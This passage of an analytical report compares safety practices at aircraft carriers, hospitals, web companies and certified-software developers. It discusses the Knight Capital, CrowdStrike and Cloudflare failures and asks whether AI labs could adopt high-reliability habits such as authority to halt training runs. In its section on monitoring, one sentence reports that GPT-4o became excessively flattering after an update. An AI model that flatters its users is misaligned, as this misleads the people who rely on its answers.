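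One case began at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, on October 25, 1962. According to the local news site Racket, a guard shot at a figure climbing the fence, and an alarm warned other bases of possible saboteurs. The figure was a black bear. NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII* reports that at Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm for nuclear war rang instead of the sabotage alarm, and pilots boarded aircraft carrying nuclear weapons before a commander who realised the mistake drove onto the runway to block the take-off. Sagan told Racket that each aircraft had a single pilot, and that only the pilot's determination and training stood in the way of using the weapon.

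In another case, several redundant telephone and telegraph links between the early-warning headquarters and the bomber command all went dead at once, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines, according to a list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The links were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a bomber already in the air near Thule confirmed by radio that no attack had taken place.

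Defenders of the Berkeley group can point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, as Leveson and colleagues note. Leveson and colleagues add that Sagan's cases can be read either as luck or as proof of strong defences. La Porte and Rochlin also disputed Sagan's description of their theory in 1994. The evidence does not settle the argument, but the bomber near Thule is more reassuring than the commander's car at Volk Field. The bomber was an existing backup that used a different route, while the car was an improvisation, and no one could estimate how often such an improvisation would work.

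Sagan's cases also raise doubts about how well organisations learn from near misses. Learning requires honest reports, but employees have to keep working with the colleagues they report on. In *Risky Information*, Mascini (1998) analysed 208 accident and near-accident reports from an industrial company. Employees judged colleagues more leniently the more closely they worked with them. They were harsher when the event had done no damage, perhaps because the colleague was less likely to get into trouble. Closeness, rank and consequences together explained about 40% of the variation in harshness, but only 16 of the 194 judgements in this analysis concerned someone senior to the writer. The study covered a single factory that was not one of the Berkeley group's organisations, so it can't show that carriers had the same problem. It suggests that collecting reports is not enough, since they may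 be least candid about the people the writer knows best.

### Reliability is not safety

Leveson and colleagues' more basic objection concerns the word "reliability". A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A system can have either property without the other. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed even though every part worked. Extending its legs produced a stray signal, as engineers expected, and the software treated this signal as a landing and shut off the engines, as its specification required.

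Relying on automated tests for continuous deployment is a serious problem here. Tests mostly check whether software does what someone specified, so a build can pass them all and still be dangerous because the specification missed an interaction. On a carrier, a dozen listeners can catch one sailor's wrong setting. Running extra copies of a program may not give the same protection, because they all contain the same design error.

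Leveson and colleagues also argue that carriers are less complex and less tightly coupled than the Berkeley group supposed. In peacetime, a crew can delay aircraft or send them elsewhere. The well-known authority of the lowest-ranking sailor is limited to stopping a landing and does not extend to ordering one. At sea, with little other traffic, stopping a landing is almost always safe. The same decision is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who abandoned a landing have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

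Anyone giving junior staff the power to stop work should therefore check that stopping leads to a safe state. A software team that cancels a release usually keeps a version whose faults it already knows. But if attackers are using a security hole in the old version, cancelling the release is dangerous too.

Finally, Leveson and colleagues argue that the organisations the group studied had unusual advantages: nearly complete technical knowledge, equipment that changed slowly, and few conflicts between safety and their other aims. The first two points are strong, and they limit what an AI company can borrow. The third goes too far. Rochlin and colleagues saw crews pack the deck with aircraft to increase the ship's fighting power, although this made moving them more dangerous, and saw the Navy cut training to save money. Carriers had conflicts between safety and performance even in peacetime,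 but they had no competitors to lose customers to if they postponed a flight.

### Hospitals that copied the model

Some hospitals set out to become high-reliability organisations, so they offer a better test of the habits than the carriers do. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported a fall in serious safety events over about eight years of changes to its management and culture. This is encouraging, but the "serious safety event rate" is too vaguely defined to show how many patients avoided harm because of the programme. A before-and-after record also can't separate the effect of the habits from everything else that changed in eight years, or from changes in how staff classified events.

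*Safety III* (2026), which advocates a rival approach based on systems engineering, says that outside a few targeted areas, American healthcare has made only limited progress against preventable harm since a landmark report in 1999. This is only weak evidence against the five habits, because hospitals adopted them to very different degrees. A convincing trial would introduce the habits at different hospitals on randomly chosen dates and count outcomes that staff could not easily reclassify, such as deaths.

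Hospitals may also gain less than carriers. Leveson and colleagues point out that medicine often trades one risk for another, because withholding a treatment can also harm the patient. An emergency department cannot postpone its patients the way a peacetime carrier can cancel a day's flying in bad weather.

### Could an AI company work like a carrier?

People who work on AI safety have debated whether AI companies should become high-reliability organisations. The case is strongest for a company that plans to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, because that plan works only if the company is prepared to stop at any step. Advocates argue that this readiness has to be among the leadership's top three priorities, because a company will set aside its seventh priority whenever it conflicts with a deadline. They also want companies to start early. If a hospital group needed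 eight years to change its culture, a lab that expects very powerful AI within two or three years cannot wait until the danger is obvious.

Some sceptics think carriers are the wrong model, because carriers operate mature technology and AI labs invent new technology. They prefer the example of companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars. These companies often have a separate verification team, sometimes larger than the design team, that tries to find as many important faults as possible. A self-driving car company may also start with certain streets, weather and hours, and widen these limits as evidence accumulates. This example addresses Leveson's point about stable technology better than the carrier does. It works less well if a single failure could be catastrophic, because a limited trial is useful only if its failures are small.

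Others doubt that any company will build such a culture without outside pressure. The organisations the Berkeley group studied either belonged to the government or answered to regulators. The need for outside pressure is also a weakness of the proposal to copy INPO.

Imported practices may also become symbolic. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI developers for adopting audits and documentation as rituals, without checking whether they make anything safer. Staff can come to treat carrying out risk management procedures as the goal. The paper addresses present systems and rejects the focus on hypothetical future AI, but its criticism applies even more strongly to rare catastrophes. A carrier crew might land 150 to 250 aircraft on a busy day and would soon notice a useless check. An AI lab cannot rehearse losing control of a system more capable than any it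 has built, so a useless safeguard could look effective for years.

Labs can still rehearse parts of the response. They can measure how long it takes to shut down a group of AI agents, plant a fault to see whether reviewers find it, or have a junior engineer halt a training run without warning. Kroll and colleagues also recommend senior safety roles and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for problems. These roles and rewards would give some support to the sailor's authority to stop work in a company where stopping costs money.

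A longer halt would be harder for a lab than for the Navy. Pausing a training run usually leaves the model in a safe state, much as stopping a landing on the open sea does. But managers would have to find other work for the staff, and researchers who disagreed with the pause could leave for a less careful competitor and take their knowledge with them.

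## Web software released many times a day, and three releases that failed

Unlike carrier crews, web companies let some mistakes reach a few users and rely on automated systems to detect the damage and undo it within minutes. This lets them release very often. Amazon made about 136,000 deployments a day in 2015, according to the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), an annual survey by a research group at Google Cloud. The method has also failed badly. One faulty change nearly bankrupted a stockbroker in August 2012, another crashed millions of computers in July 2024, and a third cut off many websites in November 2025.

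### From a developer's change to every user

Automated tests run on every change a developer submits, and a failed test blocks the change. Some harmful changes still pass, but web companies accept this because they have further barriers.

The next is staged release, also called a canary release after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects other firms' websites from data centres in hundreds of cities, describes its process in *Code Orange* (2025). New software handles the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees first, then that of a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team must decide beforehand which measurements would count as failure, how fast to widen the release, and what to do if it goes wrong. An automated system follows this plan and checks the measurements at every step. If a step fails, the system returns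 the service to its previous version (a rollback) without waiting for a person.

Monitoring is probably the weakest part. Crashes and error messages are easy to count, but an error count would not have revealed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become excessively flattering after an update in 2025. Rollback restores the old software, but it cannot unsend an e-mail or cancel a completed share purchase.

Google's reliability engineers added a rule for deciding how fast to release. The company sets a target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time, and treats the other 0.1% as an error budget. That allows about 43 minutes of complete failure over thirty days. Developers may use up the budget on risky releases, but once it is gone, new features have to wait. Developers who want to keep releasing therefore have a reason to care about reliability, as do the operators who get woken at night when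 a release goes wrong.

An error budget suits failures that add up slowly and that customers forgive. It resets each period, but better reliability in the next period can't make up for a destroyed plant. A high-reliability organisation could still use an error budget for minor faults, such as late maintenance or false alarms, if it kept them separate from anything that could kill people.

After a serious failure, engineers hold a blameless review. Software firms took the idea from aviation, where pilots can report honest mistakes confidentially with some protection from punishment, and from accident researchers who treated "human error" as a reason to investigate further. The reviewers reconstruct what the engineer could see at the time, ask why the action looked sensible, and list changes to the system. An engineer who expects to be fired may leave out the detail that explains the failure.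 But people can have reasons to be less than candid even without the threat of punishment. The factory workers in Mascini's study went easier on colleagues they worked with closely.

### How much a small first stage protects

Suppose a faulty change breaks 1,000 requests a minute when every user has it, and engineers take ten minutes to notice and reverse it. A full release would break 10,000 requests. Releasing to 1% of users first would break 100, if harm is proportional to the share of users exposed and engineers detect the fault just as quickly.

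However, detection may take longer in a smaller release. If an alarm goes off after 50 failed requests, it takes three seconds in a full release and five minutes at 1%, and those 50 failures happen either way. The smaller release reduces only the number of failures between the alarm and the repair. A small first stage therefore helps most when the alarm goes off after few failures and people take a long time to fix the problem.

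The problem is different when a failure can't be undone. Suppose one run in a million causes such a disaster, and full release means 100 million runs. If each run has an independent chance *q* of disaster, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Share of full use | Runs | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 million | 63% |
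| 10% | 10 million | 99.995% |
| 100% | 100 million | Virtually certain |

The 1% stage worked well for broken requests, but now there is a 63% chance that the disaster it was supposed to prevent will happen during the stage itself. A company could keep the chance near 1% by stopping at 10,000 runs, but it would learn very little, because 99 times in 100 nothing would happen. Even the million runs of the 1% stage would pass without incident 37% of the time, and managers might then treat the clean record as a reason to release to everyone. Testing before release has the same limit.

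Near misses can make staged release useful again. Suppose that for every disaster there are a hundred harmless events with the same cause, and that monitoring can recognise them. The first event will then be harmless about 99% of the time, so a team that stops the release at once will usually avoid the disaster. But near misses are hard to recognise. Staff at Three Mile Island had seen most of that accident's component failures before and carried on.

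Staged release works best against a fault that breaks every machine it reaches, because ten machines are enough to expose it. CrowdStrike sent a fault of this kind to all its customers at once.

### What the DORA surveys found

DORA's work goes back to research that Gene Kim, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble were doing in 2013. Kim recalls in the 2025 foreword that many companies then dared to deploy only once a year, because each deployment took hundreds of error-prone manual steps and often caused chaos. The researchers found that several deployments a day were realistic, and their results suggested that reliability required smaller and much more frequent deployments.

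DORA now uses five measures. Three concern throughput: how long a change takes to go live, how often the team deploys, and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment. The other two concern instability: the change fail rate, which is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the rework rate, which is the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, explains that recovery time used to count as a measure of stability. DORA regrouped the measures in 2024 because the change fail rate kept behaving differently from the rest. This suggests that speed and stability are less closely linked than the slogan "faster is safer" implies.

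There are good reasons to think frequent deployment and stability are linked, since small changes are easier to repair and a team that deploys daily gets a lot of practice. But the surveys rely on what people say about their own teams, and the same respondent reports both speed and stability. Good automated tests could also produce both, in which case deploying more often would not by itself improve stability.

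The change fail rate is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how many failures occur. At a rate of 5%, a team deploying twice a year has one failure a decade, while a team deploying fifty times a day has two or three a day. The second team may well be doing better if it runs a shopping site, where each failure is small and brief, but not if a failure could be irreversible.

DORA's measures also don't include how much damage a failure does. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, but under these measures the incident would count as one failed deployment with a fairly quick recovery.

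### AI-written code and instability

In 2024, DORA found that teams using more AI had lower throughput and lower stability. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, but still with greater instability. About 95% of respondents used AI and over 80% thought it had made them more productive, though 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced.

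As quoted by RedMonk, DORA estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report better code quality but also more instability. Perhaps each change contains better code but has become larger and harder to review, or perhaps people overrate code they produced with AI. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, since teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

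DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI coding tools counts instability as a cost. Its sample calculation assumes that a company's change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% after it adopts AI, and puts the cost of the extra downtime at $344,000 (InfoQ, 2026). Because the rise is assumed, it is not evidence of AI's actual effect. According to the report, the cost does not justify delaying adoption.

There is no newer survey to show whether the problem has eased. DORA announced around the start of September that it would not run its annual survey in 2026, according to Circei (2026) in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*. Circei heads a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams and so has an interest in what replaces the survey, but fairly points out that developers' impressions have been the weakest part of the evidence on AI and productivity.

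Measurements from build systems are more recent and somewhat more encouraging. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026, collected by CircleCI, which sells such services. Success rates on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken builds sooner. Most teams still weren't delivering faster, because AI had made work much easier to start than to review and integrate. These figures are weak evidence about failures that reach users, since a build that fails its tests is usually stopped before release.

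An increase in the number of changes can by itself strain the safeguards. Spotify's developers more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response. If a company doubled its releases and its failure rate rose from 5% to 6%, it would have 2.4 times as many failures. It would need more capacity to detect and reverse them, even if its developers thought the code had improved.

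### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took customers' "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders, and sent these to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for retail investors on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong.

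The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that the function used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. If activated, it would now send child orders indefinitely. Knight intended to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code.

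Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time, starting on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Installing the code in stages probably couldn't have revealed the mistake, because customers had no reason to send the orders that would trigger the old function until the exchange's programme started.

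From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server sent so many child orders for 212 customer orders that they produced four million trades in about 45 minutes, or some 1,500 a second. While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

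Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million on them, roughly $10 million per minute of trading. Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Other investors were also affected, since Knight accounted for more than half the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%.

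Frequent release did not cause this failure. Knight was making one change for a date it knew in advance, and a firm that deployed every day would probably have used a script to copy the code to all eight servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the disaster. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were piling up, but no automatic control enforced it. Such a control would have helped even if nobody had found the missed server. Staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router from the market, but they had no guidance on when to do so, and their authority to stop work was less clear than that of the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier.

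The new code ran correctly on seven servers, so more testing of that code would not have helped much. The fault came from the combination of a reused flag, a leftover function and an incomplete installation, and Knight had no checks for any of these. The rollback failed because customers' orders kept arriving with the flag in its new meaning after engineers had restored the old code.

Knight had an earlier warning. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster-recovery test, a trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A blameless review can have the same weakness if the engineers stop after fixing the immediate fault.

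### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. The update crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide, according to The Hacker News (2024).

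CrowdStrike changed Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program went through extensive tests, including Microsoft's certification for Windows. Between versions, the company sent out small files specifying what suspicious behaviour Falcon should look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these files as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but Falcon's kernel driver acted on their contents, so a bad file could crash a computer just as bad code could. Certification covered only the files that existed when a version was tested.

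The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike introduced a type of file with 21 fields, although the program supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for five months because every file had a wildcard in the last field, which allowed any value, so the program never looked for the missing one. The test files had the same wildcard. Several releases went out without trouble, which must have made the files look safer than they were.

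One of the new entries on July 19 required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's automatic validator approved it because the validator was also written for 21 values. Falcon then tried to read a value past the end of its list, which crashed Windows. The company had stress-tested the first entry of this type, but its procedures did not require the same test for later ones.

Pressure for speed contributed to this failure. CrowdStrike distributed these files quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, which helps explain why the files got lighter checks than the program did. But CrowdStrike could have sent the file to a few hundred computers first. The fault appeared the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification, so this first stage would almost certainly have exposed it. Other customers would have waited perhaps an hour longer for the new detection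 rule.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but it could not fix many of those that had. Falcon starts early in the boot process, so these machines crashed again before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. The number of Windows machines online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

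Most of CrowdStrike's repairs addressed the particular fault. Engineers made the program check the number of fields and wrote tests that put a real value in each one. The company also began to release the files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and gave customers more control over when to accept them. Staging is the more valuable repair because it limits the damage from faults nobody anticipated.

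### Cloudflare's oversized file

Fifteen months after CrowdStrike published its analysis, Cloudflare had a very similar failure. Cloudflare's network uses a machine-learning model to tell human visitors from automated ones, and a small file lists the model's input features. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new version of the file, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in the network.

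The outage began after Cloudflare engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, as part of work to make it more secure (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that generated the feature file then began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. When the duplicates pushed the file past that limit, the software stopped with an error instead of continuing with the old file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

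Engineers were making the permissions change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that they had already changed. The network therefore recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked like an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019. The disruption lasted about three hours, judging by the review's timeline, or two hours and ten minutes according to the later *Code Orange* plan. Either duration would use up at least three months of a 99.9% error budget.

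A second outage followed on December 5, when Cloudflare failed to serve 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare says its engineers were gradually raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so they switched it off. This must have seemed trivial, since customers did not depend on the tool. But the engineers used a configuration system that could not roll out changes gradually, and this second change caused the outage.

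Cloudflare was already releasing software several times a day through its staged system, and neither outage came from one of those releases. Configuration changes did not go through that system because engineers thought of them as adjustments to running software and valued being able to make them within seconds. The company now says this speed is useful but "rarely necessary". The November file also came from Cloudflare's own database, so the software checked it less strictly than it would have checked a file from a customer.

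The five-minute schedule spread the bad file quickly, but Cloudflare could have kept the schedule and avoided most of the harm if the software had rejected the file and kept using the previous one. Cloudflare's systems now do this where possible, under its "fail small" programme, completed in 2026. If no earlier file is available, the software lets traffic through unfiltered. That default is reasonable for a bot filter but would be a poor choice for a safeguard against something dangerous.

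Cloudflare also built a tool that releases configuration in stages, monitors it, and reverses it automatically. These changes did not require fewer releases. In one week, engineers started more than 50 deployments of a single system. Each deployment went to free customers first and reached the most critical customers more slowly.

Other parts of the programme look more like high-reliability practice. During the outages, security controls kept Cloudflare's staff from the tools they needed, and some of those tools ran on the network that had failed. The company created backup access to 18 important services and rehearsed its use with over 200 people on April 7, 2026. It also wrote its engineering rules into a common standard, and AI reviewers check every proposed code change against it.

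Cloudflare says the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible, but it concerns a fault the company already understands. Cloudflare had another outage on February 20, 2026, while the programme was under way, this time in the system that announces customers' internet addresses. Cloudflare (2026) explains that this system still relied on risky manual steps, which the programme was meant to remove.

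CrowdStrike said publicly in August 2024 that content files need staged release, yet Cloudflare still sent its configuration everywhere at once in November 2025. Software companies publish unusually frank reviews of their failures, and are more open about them than nuclear plants are about their ratings. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends people to plants to check whether they have acted on incidents elsewhere, and nobody does this for software companies.

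## Certified software for trains, medical devices and aircraft

Software that controls a train's brakes or an insulin pump usually can't go into use until someone outside the development team accepts the evidence that it is safe. Some developers of certified software have adopted agile methods anyway, and their experience is the most direct evidence on whether agile development is compatible with high-reliability practice. It suggests that they can design and test in short cycles, but that preparing the safety evidence for approval slows them down. Hardly anyone has measured whether their products cause more or fewer accidents.

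### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical process. Other standards adapt it to particular industries, including railways. DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft, and IEC 62304 covers software in medical devices. All three require more work where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, for example, and IEC 62304 puts software in its strictest class if a failure could cause death or serious injury.

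The work starts with a hazard analysis, which companion standards govern for aircraft and medical devices. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* gives an example from a system that controls small rescue drones. One hazard was a wrong GPS position, which could cause two drones to collide and fall on bystanders. The team therefore required each drone's position to be accurate to within one metre. To meet this requirement, it made design decisions such as using two independent ways of finding a drone's position in cities. Trace links connect the hazard to the requirement, the design, the code and the tests. An engineer who later changes the positioning code can follow the links back to see which accident it is meant to prevent.

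Someone other than the developer has to check the work. Heeager and Nielsen (2020), in *Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software*, note that the railway standard EN 50128 requires different people to write the code and to test it. At the strictest level of DO-178C, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which is very expensive. Developers also have to document all this, because an assessor who did not see the work being done must judge it from the records.

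According to Heeager and Nielsen, these standards do not prescribe an order of work, so a team doesn't have to write the whole specification, then all the code, then all the tests. But the requirements appear in roughly that sequence, and a team that works differently has to show that it still meets them.

### SafeScrum, step by step

Scrum is a widely used agile method. A team works in fixed periods called sprints, usually a few weeks long, and takes its tasks from a prioritised list called a backlog. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2012), in *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software*, went through the 372 requirements in the software part of IEC 61508 and asked whether a Scrum team would meet each one. They had doubts about 49. They then designed a variant, SafeScrum, that keeps everything except software development outside the sprints:

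1. Before the first sprint, engineers describe the system's surroundings, analyse the hazards, choose the integrity level and set the overall safety requirements.
2. The team keeps two backlogs, one for functions, which change often, and one for safety requirements, which are fairly stable. Cross-references show which functions affect which safety requirements.
3. In each sprint, developers take the most important items, typically write tests before the code, and bring the trace links up to date.
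4. At the end of the sprint, the team checks the new piece of software against its functional and safety requirements. An independent safety validator can take part.
5. The customer reorders the backlogs in light of the results, while decisions about new safety requirements stay outside the sprints.
6. After the last sprint, a final safety validation covers the whole system.

Customers may be unable to install each piece of software as the team finishes it, but the team can run it in a simulation. SafeScrum therefore speeds up design and testing but not release.

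The team and the assessor would have to be flexible on the remaining fifteen requirements. Seven of these concerned documentation and proof that the team had followed the standard. The researchers proposed solving this partly with records that took less work to produce, such as a photograph of the whiteboard from a planning meeting, together with printouts of the tests and their results. At least some assessors told them this would be acceptable.

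In this desk study, three experts assessed a method they had devised themselves, and they asked for companies to try it. The method has since gained some official acceptance. SINTEF's *SafeScrum*, a page from the Norwegian research institute where two of them worked, reports that certification bodies agreed in 2015 to accept the approach. The third edition of IEC 61508, on which voting closed on November 13, 2026, adds requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests after a change (IEC 2026). But SINTEF also found that some manufacturers did not issue their safety case until six months after writing the last code, a delay that shorter sprints would not have reduced much.

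Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser object that SafeScrum separates safety work from development too sharply. Their drone team spent about 80 person-hours on hazard analysis at the start and still discovered many hazards later, during field tests and conversations with the drones' future users. They cite a survey of 31 practitioners, half of whom reported that early analysis did not always find the safety problems. Their version, SafetyScrum, makes hazard analysis a regular part of the cycle and appoints a "safety master", who decides whether the product is safe to release. SafetyScrum is probably better for a new technology, where nobody can list the hazards in advance, but SafeScrum protects better against a team in a hurry, because the team cannot rewrite its own safety requirements.

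### Which agile assumptions hold

Altran UK's engineers, who built the iFACTS air traffic control system, assessed agile practices one by one in their 2017 article *What Can Agile Methods Bring to High-Integrity Software Development?* They found no conflict between high-integrity development and continuous integration, automated regression tests or planned iteration. Most difficulties came from agile teams' assumptions about their customers and equipment.

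| Agile assumption | Problem in certified software | Altran's response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can use each build at once | Acceptance and regulatory review can take months | Run several builds in parallel, on schedules that fit the customer's and regulator's |
| Short "user stories" can serve as requirements | Stories are examples, and a dangerous case may fall between them | Write a specification that covers all inputs and states |
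| Test equipment is fast and plentiful | There may be only one or two slow rigs with the real hardware | Test on ordinary computers, then repeat the tests on the real hardware |
| The customer will pay for work whose scope may change | Many customers want a fixed price | Sign one contract for requirements and architecture, and a second for the iterations |

The weakness of user stories is the most serious of these for safety. A story describes something a user wants to do, such as landing a drone beside a river. A collection of stories can leave out what happens if the wind rises or a sensor fails during the landing. Lockheed Martin's engineers instead used tables to specify critical functions for the mission computers of the C-130J transport aircraft. The tables were simple enough for other engineers to understand and precise enough to check the code against.

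Altran proposes an "evidence engine" to handle the paperwork. A server that already builds and tests the software automatically could also produce the trace reports and other documents that a regulator wants. This might remove much of the delay that SINTEF observed, although an assessor would still need time to read the results.

### A Scrum team inside a slower project

Heeager and Nielsen studied a team with much less control over its surroundings. A large Danish pharmaceutical company was developing a medical device under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, with over 100 people on the project. The software team, which grew to 30, adopted Scrum on its own initiative. The overall project followed a V-model, which pairs each stage of specification with a stage of testing, and nobody could move to the next stage without delivering the required documents. The researchers conducted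 27 interviews in two rounds over almost two years and watched the team's meetings.

Developers came to like the two-week sprints, which forced them to divide their work into small tasks and made it easier to estimate. But they could not change the requirements at the same pace. The project arranged its documents in a hierarchy, and changing one near the top meant a long approval process. That is reasonable for the hazard analysis, but the marketing group had also put detailed and sometimes conflicting product requirements into high-level documents, so ordinary corrections were slow too. Heeager and Nielsen suggest keeping safety requirements high in the hierarchy and moving functional ones lower, where a team can change them more easily.

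The team wrote most of its documents solely to prove compliance, and few people read them. Developers discussed safety problems in their daily meetings instead. This was efficient, but the developers did not work from the documents an assessor would examine, so errors in those documents could go unnoticed for a long time.

Testing also fell behind. Managers wanted new features to show to senior executives and marketing staff, so developers often postponed tests of individual components to finish them. The faults then turned up in tests of the whole system, where each correction required a formal procedure. The team had adopted agile's short cycles without the constant testing that is supposed to make them safe. A study of one company can't establish how common this is, although pressure to demonstrate features also exists outside pharmaceuticals. Heeager and Nielsen do not report how the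 device performed in patients' hands.

### What 72 studies measured

*A Systematic Literature Review on Application of Agile Software Development Process Models* (Maqsood, Choma and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 studies of agile methods in safety-critical systems. The newest study dates from 2020, so the review contains nothing on AI-written code.

| Type of study | Number |
|---|---|
| Example application | 21 |
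| Case study | 16 |
| Literature review | 13 |
| Survey or interviews | 10 |
| Experience report | 8 |
| Experiment | 2 |
| Field study | 1 |
| Action research | 1 |

Maqsood and colleagues conclude that no agile method suits safety-critical work in its original form, but that hybrids with traditional planning have worked well. They recommend completing the requirements and the plan before the project starts, then building the software in increments. That is stricter than SafetyScrum, which was designed in the expectation that hazards would keep turning up. Medical devices were the most common subject, with 15 studies, perhaps because their software is usually smaller and simpler than a train's or an aircraft's. Only two studies concerned nuclear plants, and one space.

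The review has no category for accidents, recalls or dangerous failures, so it can't show how many studies measured them, but probably very few did. Only one of the 72 titles mentions an effect on reliability, and it refers only to "predictors" of it. The most specific benefit in the review is that one medical device company developed its software 7% faster. Much of the research consists of pilots and experiments, and some of it is weak. When two reviewers scored ten randomly chosen studies for rigour on a scale from 0 to 3, half got 1 or less.

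These studies are fair evidence that an agile team can satisfy an assessor, but hardly any evidence about whether its products hurt fewer people. Companies are reluctant to share project data, as Maqsood and colleagues note, and those whose experiments failed have little reason to publish. Even with full access, researchers would struggle to compare the accident rates of agile and traditional projects, because serious failures of certified software are rare.

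### Why testing can't certify a very rare failure

Rarity is also a problem for developers who want to prove that a product is safe. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). For a 95% upper bound on the rate after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand hours of testing without a failure support the claim that software fails no more than about three times per thousand hours. A common target for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They could finish in 34 years by testing 10,000 copies at once, if the tests represented real flying conditions and nobody changed the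 software.

The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They also cite a computer for urban trains whose target is a thousand times stricter.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the apparent shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They applied this to six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion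 ten-hour flights, and finding the last bug would take about another 340,000 years. Later bugs are harder to find because they rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and choose the output by a vote among them. The calculation then depends on the versions failing independently, which Butler and Finelli argue nobody can verify at such low failure rates.

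Testing can work for a system that rarely receives input. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of about 16 months. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so engineers can't speed up its tests in this way.

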